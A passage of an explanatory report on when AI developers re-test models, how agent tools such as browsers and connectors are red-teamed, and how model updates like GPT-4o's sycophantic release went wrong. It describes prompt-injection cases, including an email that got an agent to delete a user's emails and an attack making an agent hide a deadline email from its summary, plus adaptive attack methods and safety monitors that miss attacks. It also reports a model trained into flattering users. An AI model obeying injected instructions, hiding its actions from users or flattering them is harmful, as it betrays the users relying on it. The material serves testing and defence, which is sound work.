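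Now suppose the developer releases no new models but gives the tested model a browser in the third week. The model's effective compute relative to the last test is still 1, because Anthropic's measure compares pretrained models, and the next assessment is still due at month six. Customers could use the browser for more than five months before either trigger required anyone to assess it. The same would be true of a mailbox or a payment service.

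The policy did offer some protection. The original assessment should already have considered what an attacker could do with tools, including one as foreseeable as a browser. The Responsible Scaling Officer could also order an early assessment. So if the first test had been thorough, a five-month delay might matter little for the dangers the policy covered, such as help with a biological weapon.

But a browser also creates dangers that the policy was not designed to measure. For the furniture shop, prompt injection would most likely lead to fraud or a leak of customer data. Those harms are far less severe than a catastrophe, so the shop and the developer needed another process to catch them.

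### Triggers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft

In its first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI set a shorter compute interval. It promised evaluations "at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs", as quoted by the AI blogger thezvi in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the tests would include fine-tuned and specially prompted versions of a model, to reflect the worst case OpenAI knew of. One definition of high cyber risk referred to a "tool-augmented model", so tools counted in judging how dangerous a model was. The 2x rule, however, was based on compute increases during training.

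By April 2025, OpenAI had less reason to rely on training computation to decide when to re-test its models. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that advances in reasoning were unlocking new capabilities with less training than before, so the company was releasing better models more often. OpenAI planned to use automated evaluations that could keep up with the releases, and occasional deeper studies to check the automated results.

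The second framework also tied testing to deployments. It covered new frontier models, agents that substantially advanced what AI could do, and smaller updates with unexpectedly large gains. It also covered significant changes in how OpenAI deployed an existing model, such as offering fine-tuning access, releasing the weights or adding major new features. These changes counted if they meant that OpenAI's existing report on the model's capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably applied. Of the frameworks compared here, this one came closest to naming the furniture shop's browser as a reason to test again. But OpenAI decided which features were significant, which is harder for an outsider to check than a date.

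Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, resembled Anthropic's original rule. The company aimed to test after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Its second framework, from February 2025, replaced the fixed intervals with early-warning tests. Each had an alert level meant to flag a model that might become dangerous before the next round of testing, and the company could test more often if progress sped up. The company also tried to test models with suitable scaffolds, to reflect the systems people would later build with them.

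Microsoft's framework required a new round of tests at least every six months, so that the results would reflect later enhancements such as fine-tuning and new tools. New tools were therefore a reason to re-test an existing model, but the six-month deadline did not depend on whether Microsoft had added any.

| Framework | Rise in effective compute | Calendar interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Fourfold | Three months |
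| OpenAI, 2023 | Twofold, during training | None fixed |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Sixfold | Three months of fine-tuning progress |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | None fixed | None fixed |
| Microsoft, 2025 | None fixed | Six months |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | None fixed | None fixed |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Fourfold | Six months |

By mid-2025, Anthropic was the only one of the four that still used a fixed multiple of effective compute. It dropped the fourfold rule in February 2026, when its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) made periodic risk reports central to its approach.

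A company can satisfy a fixed numerical rule to the letter by stopping at 3.9 times the effective compute, and thezvi warned that safety requirements lose their value if companies treat them as boxes to tick. Looser wording avoids that problem but makes it harder to show that a company has broken its promise. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* supported the early Anthropic and OpenAI policies overall but called them underspecified and not conservative enough. It also argued that voluntary commitments could not replace public policy.

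### How twelve companies accounted for enhancements

Most developers' promises were vaguer than Anthropic's. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that nine of twelve companies said something about when or how often they would test. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed how much the same twelve companies had committed to. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

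Seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on how often they test. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, the only one with both a compute interval and a calendar interval, scored 100%. Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored 90% for promising tests every three months or whenever performance rose sixfold.

Seven companies also scored 10% or less on describing how post-training enhancements affect their assessments. Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, at 50%. Anthropic got its score for considering widely accessible enhancements when it judged a model's capabilities, and Microsoft for testing every six months. On this evidence, a typical framework gave the public little reason to expect a new test when someone found a better way to use an old model.

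A related criterion was whether companies watched for changes outside their own models, such as more capable attackers or cheaper elicitation. A developer that tracks only its models will miss the effect of cheaper tokens. Ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. Meta scored 25% for acknowledging that cost might become less of a barrier to misuse. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50%, because it also used information from sources other than model testing.

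These scores measure written promises, not behaviour. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company may do more in private than it publishes, or may break a promise that earned it a high score. They also made judgement calls and set a deliberately demanding standard. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, so a low score on one criterion did not make a company unusual.

### How tests can underestimate danger or detect it late

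Even a company that tests on schedule can miss a dangerous capability. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) built a mathematical model of how this happens. They place danger on a single scale and assume a system's true level rises over time. In the model, testers run many tests of different severity and take the most dangerous ability they find as their estimate of that level. The estimate is always a lower bound, because a system can't pass a test above its true level and imperfect tests can miss abilities below it.

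The quality of the tests appears in the model as a detection rate, r(u), at each level of danger u. If the system's true level is y, the probability that the tests find nothing above a threshold T is

exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from T to y.

Testers are less likely to miss the crossing when the tests are more sensitive or the system is further past the threshold. If the detection rate is a constant k and the system is high on the scale, the estimate falls below the true level by about 1/k on average, which is the estimate's bias.

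In the main example, danger is scored from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and the system gains one unit of danger per step of AI progress. Testers notice the crossing after an average delay of 0.5 steps with good tests and 1.5 steps with tests a quarter as sensitive. With the less sensitive tests, there is also a just under 10% chance that they never notice. A detection rate of 0.5 gives this result, since danger rises five units past the threshold and exp(−0.5 × 5) is about 0.08.

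The results get worse when testers have few tests for the most severe dangers. Bova and colleagues lowered the detection rate to 0.1 for everything above level 6, as might happen if evaluators ran out of money to design harder tests. The chance of missing the threshold crossing rose to 40% with the weaker tests but stayed at about 10% with the good ones, which still worked well for one unit of danger above the threshold. When they instead moved the threshold into the poorly tested range, the chance was above 80% with both sets of tests.

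Bova and colleagues recommend dividing resources between the hardest tests and tests close to the current estimate of the system's capability. If testers put all their effort into the most severe dangers, they badly underestimate the system until it reaches the range their tests cover, and they may then discover that it is already dangerous.

The model helps explain why Anthropic might prefer fewer, better assessments. If a dangerous ability is equally likely to appear at any time between two tests, the average wait for the next test is 1.5 months on a three-month schedule and three months on a six-month one. The extra six weeks or so may be worthwhile if the longer schedule produces much more sensitive tests. But Bova and colleagues assume that an old test gives the same result each time, so testers learn nothing by repeating it on an unchanged system. A scheduled re-test of such a system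 is useful only if the testers bring the tools, scaffolds and prompts that people have developed since the last one.

The numbers are illustrative and don't come from any real company's tests. The model leaves out false alarms and puts all dangers on one scale, though a real system might be harmless at biology and very good at fraud. Danger also rises steadily in the model, but a new tool can raise it in a day, when the next scheduled test may be months away.

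Bova and colleagues identify several pressures that can make testing worse. Competition draws money towards releasing products and away from building harder tests, and faster progress leaves less time to build them. A company close to a deadline may also dismiss a real warning as a false positive and then design new tests that support its decision. The company then treats the system as safer than it is, even though its tests detected the danger quickly.

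## Red-teaming new tools, from plugins to browsers

The fixed compute and calendar triggers did not require developers to test a model when they gave it a new tool. Developers tested their larger tool launches anyway, mostly for harms far short of a catastrophe, such as stolen emails or an unwanted purchase. In 2023 they described red teamers' findings in words. By 2026 they were publishing the share of attacks that succeeded, and some tests let attackers revise a failed attack and try again.

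### Plugins and computer use, 2023 and 2024

Before March 2023, ChatGPT could only write text. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) announced connections to a web browser, a tool for running code, and services such as Expedia and Instacart. ChatGPT could now look up current information or act in another company's system at a user's request. OpenAI's staff and outside collaborators attacked the plugins before release. They found that, without safeguards, plugins could carry out prompt injection, send fraudulent emails and spam, bypass safety restrictions, and misuse the information they received.

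OpenAI responded mainly by limiting the tools. The browser could fetch pages but couldn't submit forms, and code ran in an isolated environment without internet access. OpenAI first gave access to a small group of users and developers. The announcement didn't report how often the attacks had worked, so readers couldn't judge how much the limits helped. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety expert who red-teamed GPT-4, told the Financial Times (2023) that plugins risked creating a world in which humans were "out of the loop".

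In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could look at screenshots, move a cursor and type. It could potentially use almost any program a person could, so nobody could list all its tools in advance. According to Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*, it scored only 14.9% on OSWorld, a test of computer tasks on which people score 70% to 75%. Anthropic checked whether the new skill increased catastrophic risks and kept the model at ASL-2, reasoning that computer use mainly made the model's existing abilities easier to apply.

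Anthropic's safety teams also looked at more immediate risks, including prompt injection, because a screenshot of a web page can contain an attacker's instructions. Because a US election was approaching, the company monitored election-related requests and steered Claude away from posting on social media, registering web domains and using government websites. It left much of the remaining protection to customers. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) quotes Anthropic's advice to use a dedicated virtual machine, limit access to sensitive data, restrict which sites the model can reach and keep a person involved.

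Anthropic argued that it was better to introduce computer use while models needed only ASL-2 safeguards than to wait and add it to a far more dangerous model. That is reasonable if the lessons carry over to stronger models, but it also means the first customers use a product whose defences are still weak.

### Operator and ChatGPT agent, 2025

OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, could use its own browser to order groceries or book a restaurant table. The *Operator System Card* (2025) describes how OpenAI tested it, a system card being the document a developer publishes with a release to report its tests and safeguards. Staff from the safety, security and product teams first attacked a version with no safeguards, stepping in before it could do real harm. OpenAI then added safeguards and asked outside red teamers in twenty countries to get around them. Some of these testers built mock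 websites, databases and emails to demonstrate attacks safely. OpenAI acknowledged that these precautions may have kept the testers from finding the worst cases.

An agent can also do harm without an attacker. On 100 everyday tasks, the unprotected model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance, 5 of which were hard to reverse or possibly severe. In one case it set a medication reminder for the wrong date. OpenAI estimated that training Operator to ask for confirmation cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%. On 607 test tasks, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have.

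OpenAI tested for prompt injection with 31 scenarios that had fooled earlier versions of the model. Without safeguards, the model was susceptible to 62% of them. Better instructions reduced this to 47%, and the final model was susceptible to 23%. A separate monitor, which paused Operator when the screen seemed to contain an attack, caught 76 of 77 attempts from red-teaming sessions. It also flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about 0.3%. If the false alarms were independent, a session of 50 harmless screens would have about a 15% chance of at least one.

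After one red-teaming session turned up new attacks, OpenAI raised the share of attacks the monitor caught from 79% to 99% within a day. This shows how quickly a developer can respond to an attack it knows about, but the monitor had missed about a fifth of the attacks until somebody found them. OpenAI also limited Operator to a small group of users, had it refuse banking transactions, and made it pause on sensitive sites such as email when the user stopped watching.

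The tests for severe risks found little risk, partly because Operator was bad at reading the screen. In one biology task, it had to find a virus's genetic sequence and copy out the beginning. It reached the right page in all ten runs but never copied the sequence correctly. A score that is low for this reason can rise quickly when the model gets a better tool. Two months later, OpenAI offered the model to selected software developers, who could use it outside a browser and write their own system instructions. The company did new red teaming for this change and concluded that the safeguards helped but that mistakes and misuse remained possible.

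ChatGPT agent followed in July 2025. It combined Operator's browser with deep research, an OpenAI tool that searches many sources and writes a report. It also had a terminal for running code and connections to services such as Google Drive. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) warned that a prompt injection could do more damage than in earlier launches because the agent had more tools at once. OpenAI switched off ChatGPT's memory for the agent so that an attacker couldn't steal data from that memory, and limited the terminal's network access to downloading images and certain datasets.

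By then OpenAI had moved Operator to a model based on o3, its reasoning model. ChatGPT agent was better than the o3-based Operator at ignoring irrelevant instructions on web pages but worse at resisting data theft.

| Share of attacks the model resisted in the visual browser | ChatGPT agent | Operator with o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions | 95% | 89% |
| Theft of data already in the conversation | 78% | 80% |
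| Theft of data the agent would have to fetch | 67% | 75% |

These figures cover the model alone. OpenAI relied on filters, confirmations and restrictions to stop many of the attacks that got past the model, and the figures don't show how often an attack would have defeated every layer.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested the released product as a whole. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two ordinary software flaws and at first thought that nobody could exploit them. It then combined them with a prompt injection. The resulting attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Neither a test of the model alone nor an ordinary security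 review that ignored prompt injection could have found this attack.

The combination of tools also mattered for biological risk. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave ChatGPT agent ten very hard questions that depend on searching the literature. The agent answered four, while o3 averaged 1.5. This exaggerates the difference because SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. It applied its stronger biological safeguards anyway because several small improvements could together cross the threshold.

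Browsing makes such results harder to interpret because a model may find a test's answers online instead of working them out, a problem OpenAI had already discussed when it launched deep research. When OpenAI removed more of this contamination from a test on laboratory protocols, o3 with browsing scored below the 43% the company had published earlier.

### Claude in Chrome, from pilot to general release

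Unlike Operator, which worked in its own browser, Claude in Chrome works in the user's browser with the user's existing logins, so it can reach any account the user is signed in to unless something blocks it. Anthropic began a pilot with 1,000 subscribers in August 2025. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025) reports on 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios, run in a mode where Claude acted without asking for most approvals. Attacks succeeded in 23.6% of cases without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one case, an email disguised as a message from the employer's security team got Claude to delete the user's emails.

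Anthropic also tested four types of attack that exist only in browsers, such as form fields that people can't see. The safeguards reduced the success rate of these attacks from 35.7% to zero. Users could choose which sites Claude could use, and Anthropic blocked financial services and some other categories altogether. It kept the pilot small because it wanted attack success rates much closer to zero before a wider release.

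By November, Anthropic had built an automated attacker that combined known techniques and got 100 attempts in each test environment. Against Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards, 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic called a rate of about 1% a "meaningful risk" but opened the extension to all Max plan subscribers, and in December to all paying customers.

Claude in Chrome became generally available in 2026. Claude no longer needs approval for each action, because a classifier compares every planned action with the user's request and blocks it if they don't match. Other classifiers, which Anthropic calls probes, scan what Claude reads for signs of an attack. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* explains that Anthropic retired its earlier test because no attack in it succeeded against three newer models, even without these safeguards. The new test uses stronger attacks from professional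 red teamers.

| Anthropic's test | Model | Attack success without added safeguards | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, 123 cases | Pilot version | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025, adaptive attacker | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| 2026, professional red teamers' attacks | Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% |
| 2026, professional red teamers' attacks | Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |

In the 2026 test, Opus 4.5 had the best safeguards of November 2025 and Opus 5 had the current ones. Attacks on Claude Fable 5 with current safeguards succeeded 0.3% of the time, all in scenarios Anthropic rated low severity.

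The most informative results are the two for Opus 4.5, where much the same product had a rate of 1.4% on one test and 16.7% on another. Anthropic changed the model's settings and the grading between the tests, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the stronger attacks probably explain much of the difference. In December 2025, Anthropic's customers knew about the lower figure. The zero rates from 2026 may also rise once red teamers develop better attacks. An Anthropic help page gives a rate below 0.08% for Claude Opus 4.8, but that test combines known techniques and isn't comparable with those in the table.

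OpenAI has also automated much of its red-teaming. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company uses reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, to find attacks on its browser agent before criminals do. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports results from August 2026. Direct attacks in the chat worked on GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time, whereas attacks hidden in content that agents processed worked 3.77% of the time. The rates for two related models, Terra and Luna, were 3.32% and 2.94%. OpenAI's figures can't be compared with Anthropic's because each company wrote its own attacks.

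### How to test a new tool

The developers' methods differ in detail but follow a similar order. Testers first list what the system can read, what it can change and whose accounts it uses. They then look for harmful combinations, especially ways for text written by an outsider to trigger an action the outsider wants. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* added several such scenarios to AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces. In one, an agent with access to email and cloud storage could send all of the user's files to a stranger. In another, an agent with a calendar and a mailbox could send a personalised scam email to everyone the user was due to meet.

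Next, the testers write ordinary tasks, such as asking the agent to check for urgent emails. The tasks have to be realistic because an agent may behave differently when a scenario looks artificial. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues copied real software projects and used transcripts from real coding tools for the public competition in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). The testers put the hostile text only where an attacker could plausibly put it, such as in a product review, a code comment or an advertisement on a web page.

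Scoring has to cover the agent's actions as well as its reply. In one of the competition's scenarios, the attacker wants the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The user then receives an accurate-looking summary and misses the deadline. A grader who read only the summary would pass the agent. Dziemian and colleagues therefore used a program to check for the harmful action and a model to judge whether the final reply hid it. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent both took the harmful action and hid it.

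Testing whether a model can detect an attack on a web page doesn't show whether it will resist that attack as an agent. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models both as detectors and as agents. In 74% of the cases where a model followed a hidden instruction, the same model flagged the page as an attack when asked only to classify it.

Testers should also include harmless pages, since an agent that stops at every page is secure but can't do its job. GPT-6 Astra was the best general-purpose detector in the study by Chen and colleagues, yet it wrongly flagged 14% to 15% of harmless pages. Two small detectors that the team trained wrongly flagged only 1% to 7%, but they had an advantage because their training pages came from the same collection as the test pages.

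After a fix, the testers repeat the attacks that worked before and then write new ones against the repaired system. Skipping the new attacks can make a fix look far better than it is.

### What attackers achieve when they can adapt

CAISI showed in January 2025 that an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor but was still vulnerable to new ones. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote attacks for this particular model, using some of the tasks in AgentDojo's simulated office, and tried them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack worked 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in simulated banking, travel and messaging environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about the system.

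CAISI also repeated five kinds of attack 25 times each. The average success rate rose from 57% on a single attempt to 80% over 25 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success in every scenario, nearly all scenarios would have had at least one successful attack. Some scenarios must therefore have had none, which the average doesn't show. CAISI recommends reporting each task separately because tricking an agent into sending a harmless email matters much less than getting it to run a malicious program.

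Public competitions bring in many more attackers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that the security company Gray Swan ran with the UK institute in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes, making 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly. Attacks through outside content succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks through the chat. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, at 36.8% compared with 4.2%. Participants chose their own targets, so the gap may partly reflect which scenarios attracted skilled people, but OpenAI's 2026 figures show a similar pattern.

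The follow-up competition, which Dziemian and colleagues analysed, used only attacks through outside content. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The drop from the earlier competition's 27.1% is a poor measure of progress because the models and scenarios were different, most attacks in the follow-up also had to stay hidden from the user, and its organisers counted attempts instead of sessions.

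Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents were within a single turn, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, which real attackers usually don't. But the rates also count every failed experiment, so they don't measure how reliably a working attack can be reused. Working attacks on Opus 4.5 were hard to find, but when the researchers reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again.

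Participants kept finding successful attacks at a steady rate throughout the competition, so they weren't running out of ideas. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. One attack template, with small changes, succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that such contests are especially useful for testing models that already resist the known attacks in fixed tests.

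Chen and colleagues, from the AI search company Perplexity and two universities, studied attacks found on real websites. Over about a year, a public browser agent read about 58,000 pages that a panel of AI models judged to contain instructions meant to redirect an agent. Such attacks succeeded 0.5% to 4% of the time, depending on the model, when they were replayed unchanged on 1,024 tasks. When an automated attacker could revise each attack up to 64 times based on the agent's responses, the success rate rose to 31% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65% for GPT-5.5 and 79% to 95% for five other models.

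Anthropic's browser test found no successful attacks on Sonnet 5. This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' result, because they ran the model in their own test software instead of Anthropic's protected product and counted a manipulated answer as a success. In their tests, attacks that required the model to change something, such as a file or a message, succeeded 8% of the time against Sonnet 5 and 29% of the time against GPT-5.5.

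### What 300 trials without a failure can prove

Suppose testers attack an agent in 300 independent trials and no attack succeeds. If the true success rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.01. At 95% confidence, the testers can therefore rule out a rate above about 1%, but a rate just below 1% remains plausible. When no attack succeeds, this upper limit is approximately three divided by the number of trials.

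| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible success rate | Successful attacks in a million attacked sessions, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

Most sessions contain no attack. If one session in a thousand did, and 1% of those attacks succeeded, a million sessions would include 1,000 attacks and about 10 hijacked users. The developer of a product that reads public web pages doesn't control how common attacks are, and criminals will make more of them if they work.

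The trials also have to be independent, which is hard to arrange. Anthropic's 123 cases in August 2025, for example, came from 29 scenarios. If a tester made 300 trials out of 29 scenarios, and all versions of a scenario succeeded or failed together, the test would contain only 29 independent trials. Even if no attack succeeded, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as about 10%.

An adaptive attacker succeeds more often, partly through repetition and partly by learning from feedback. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the unchanged attacks worked against GPT-5.5 on 0.49% of tasks. With 64 independent tries at that rate, an attacker would have succeeded on about 27% of the tasks, but the revised attacks succeeded on 65%.

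This calculation can also overestimate the danger, as it did for Sonnet 5. The unchanged attacks worked on 2.05% of its tasks, which would imply 73% after 64 independent tries, but the actual figure was 31%. Many tasks evidently resisted nearly everything the attacker tried. Extrapolating from a single-attempt rate can therefore overstate or understate the risk from a determined attacker, so developers have to give testers a realistic number of attempts and report how success grows with that number.

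The 1% limit also applies only to attacks similar to those in the test. Real attackers don't pick attacks at random from the testers' collection. An attacker who finds one that works half the time can put it on a popular page, exposing every agent that reads the page. The 300 clean trials don't rule out such an attack, though monitoring after launch may catch it.

### Connectors that change after approval

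A company that adds another firm's connector depends on text and software it doesn't control. This arrangement goes back to the plugins of 2023. Each plugin came with a description written for the model, and OpenAI put the documentation of every enabled plugin into the conversation, so an outside firm could influence the model before the model used the firm's tool. OpenAI expected open standards for such connections to emerge.

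The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024, became the best-known standard for connecting AI applications to tools. Under MCP, a program called a server provides a list of tools and their descriptions, which the AI application passes to its model. A shop can connect its assistant to a courier's server in minutes, without writing its own integration. But the courier usually runs the server and can change it at any time. It can add a tool, rewrite a description, or alter what a tool does without changing its name or description.

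A shop can detect new tools and rewritten descriptions by storing a copy of the approved list and comparing it with the current one at each connection. It can then block anything new until someone has reviewed it. This doesn't catch changes in the server's behaviour that leave the list the same. Suppose a courier's tracking tool used to return a delivery date and now also returns the driver's notes. Even if the courier meant well, an attacker who can influence the notes can now write text that the shop's assistant reads. The shop's original test would not have covered this.

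If the courier allows it, the shop can avoid much of this problem by running a fixed version of the connector on its own computers. Otherwise, the shop can regularly call the tool with known inputs and check whether the form of the answers has changed. This catches accidental changes better than malicious ones, because a hostile server can return normal answers to the test and harmful ones to customers. It's safer to treat everything the connector returns as untrusted and to give it only the data it needs, such as a tracking number instead of the customer's full record.

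An approved supplier can still deliver content that no one has approved. Anthropic lets companies restrict Claude in Chrome to approved web domains, which prevents visits to unknown sites, but an approved domain may host documents or comments from anyone.

### Testing combinations or limiting permissions

Ten tools can form 45 pairs and 1,023 combinations of one or more. Testing every combination 300 times would take about 307,000 trials, and even if every attack failed, a true success rate of up to 1% would still be plausible for each combination. The company would have to start again whenever the model changed, and it might never finish if its connectors changed on their own.

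Testers can reduce the work by focusing on routes from what OpenAI calls "sources" to "sinks". If four of the ten tools read text from outsiders (sources) and three can do serious harm (sinks), there are twelve direct routes to test. That number is manageable, but the method depends on testers recognising every source and sink. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT agent exploited software flaws that would not have appeared on a list of sources and sinks.

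Removing a permission closes every route that depends on it, including routes nobody has thought of. An agent that can't send email can't be tricked into forwarding the inbox by email. Because their universal attacks worked so widely, Dziemian and colleagues conclude that training models to resist attacks isn't enough. They call for designs that limit what agents can do and keep untrusted text from controlling their plans.

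However, limits make a product less useful. Operator's early users had to stay at the screen while it handled their email, which defeats much of the purpose of an agent. Developers therefore tend to loosen limits over time. OpenAI said it might revisit its restrictions on ChatGPT agent's memory and terminal, and Anthropic replaced most of Claude in Chrome's approvals with a classifier. That change may not have reduced safety much, since people often approve requests without reading them, but it moved the decision from the user to a model that attackers can also try to fool.

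Limiting a model's actions also doesn't prevent it from giving users false information. In the study by Chen and colleagues, attackers trying only to change Sonnet 5's answer succeeded on 41% of tasks, about five times as often as those who needed it to change something. A shopping assistant without a payment tool can still follow instructions on a web page to recommend the wrong product.

It makes sense for most companies to limit permissions first, then test the attack routes that remain, starting with actions that nobody can undo. A small shop can cap refunds in an afternoon but may lack the resources to run 30,000 trials. The limits need testing too. A browser that can only fetch pages can still leak data through the addresses it requests, and OpenAI said in 2023 that this restriction reduced the risks but didn't eliminate them.

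## Updates to live models: failed releases and version-to-version tests

A company may not know that the model behind its assistant has changed, because developers often update a model without renaming it. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT during the model's first year, each with new post-training, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Updates of this size have changed what models refuse, how they format answers and how readily they agree with people.

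### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

In July 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, of Stanford and Berkeley, published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. In one test, they asked the model whether each of 500 numbers was prime and told it to reason step by step. The March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%. Many users already suspected that GPT-4 was getting worse, and this result seemed to prove them right.

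But all 500 numbers were prime. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also tested composite numbers and found that the March version called almost everything prime and the June version called almost everything composite. On a test made only of primes, a model that always answers "prime" gets full marks and one that always answers "composite" gets none, although neither can tell primes from composites. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the study had shown a change in the model's behaviour but not a loss of capability.

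Chen, Zaharia and Zou then added 500 composite numbers. Accuracy on the mixed set fell from 84% for the March version to 51% for the June version, about the level of chance. Giving the same answer every time can't score 84% on a balanced test, so the March version seems to have had some skill that the June version no longer showed. The team traced part of the drop to the fact that the June version was less likely to reason step by step when told to.

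The study's programming test had a similar problem. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks, which display neatly in a chat window but stop the code from running. Once the team removed the marks, the June version did better than the March one. A company whose software ran the code directly would still have had a broken product. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that changed behaviour can hurt users as much as lost capability.

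Some of the changes were probably deliberate. GPT-4 directly answered 21% of the team's sensitive questions in March and 5% in June. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a framework for judging deployed language-model systems, cites the study as evidence that behaviour can drift between releases even while overall capability improves.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and some relied on it for deeply personal advice.

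The problem came from how OpenAI trains its updates. The model writes responses, several reward signals rate them on things such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and training makes responses like the higher-rated ones more likely. For the April update, OpenAI combined several changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

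Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new signal probably also encouraged sycophancy, because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

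The update then went through OpenAI's usual review. Offline evaluations of areas such as maths, coding, chat and personality generally looked good, and the small group of users who got the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of that process.

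OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each model before launch, which it calls "vibe checks". Nobody had asked these testers to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Even so, some reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over their impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

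The A/B test was poor evidence against the testers' doubts because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model to score well on those ratings. A model that learns to please people will get good ratings from them whether or not its advice is good. An independent measure, such as whether the model corrects a user who is plainly wrong, could have exposed the problem.

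OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, April 25, and watched early use over the weekend. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system instructions, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults.

OpenAI announced new release rules on May 2. Problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality could now block a launch, even if the A/B test looked good and the only evidence of a problem was a proxy measurement or a tester's judgement. OpenAI was adding sycophancy tests to the release process and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It also said it had learned that no launch is "small", and promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. It had not announced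 this update because it expected little change.

These rules address the actual failure but leave a lot to judgement. Among many testers, someone will usually find something odd in a new model, and OpenAI didn't specify how much doubt would stop a release. But its public reporting on updates has become more detailed. In 2025 it published system cards for big launches, and by October 2026 it was publishing one for an update to existing models. That card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), has sections on jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals), mental health, obedience to restrictions and performance in cases that users had flagged.

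### Grok's changed instructions

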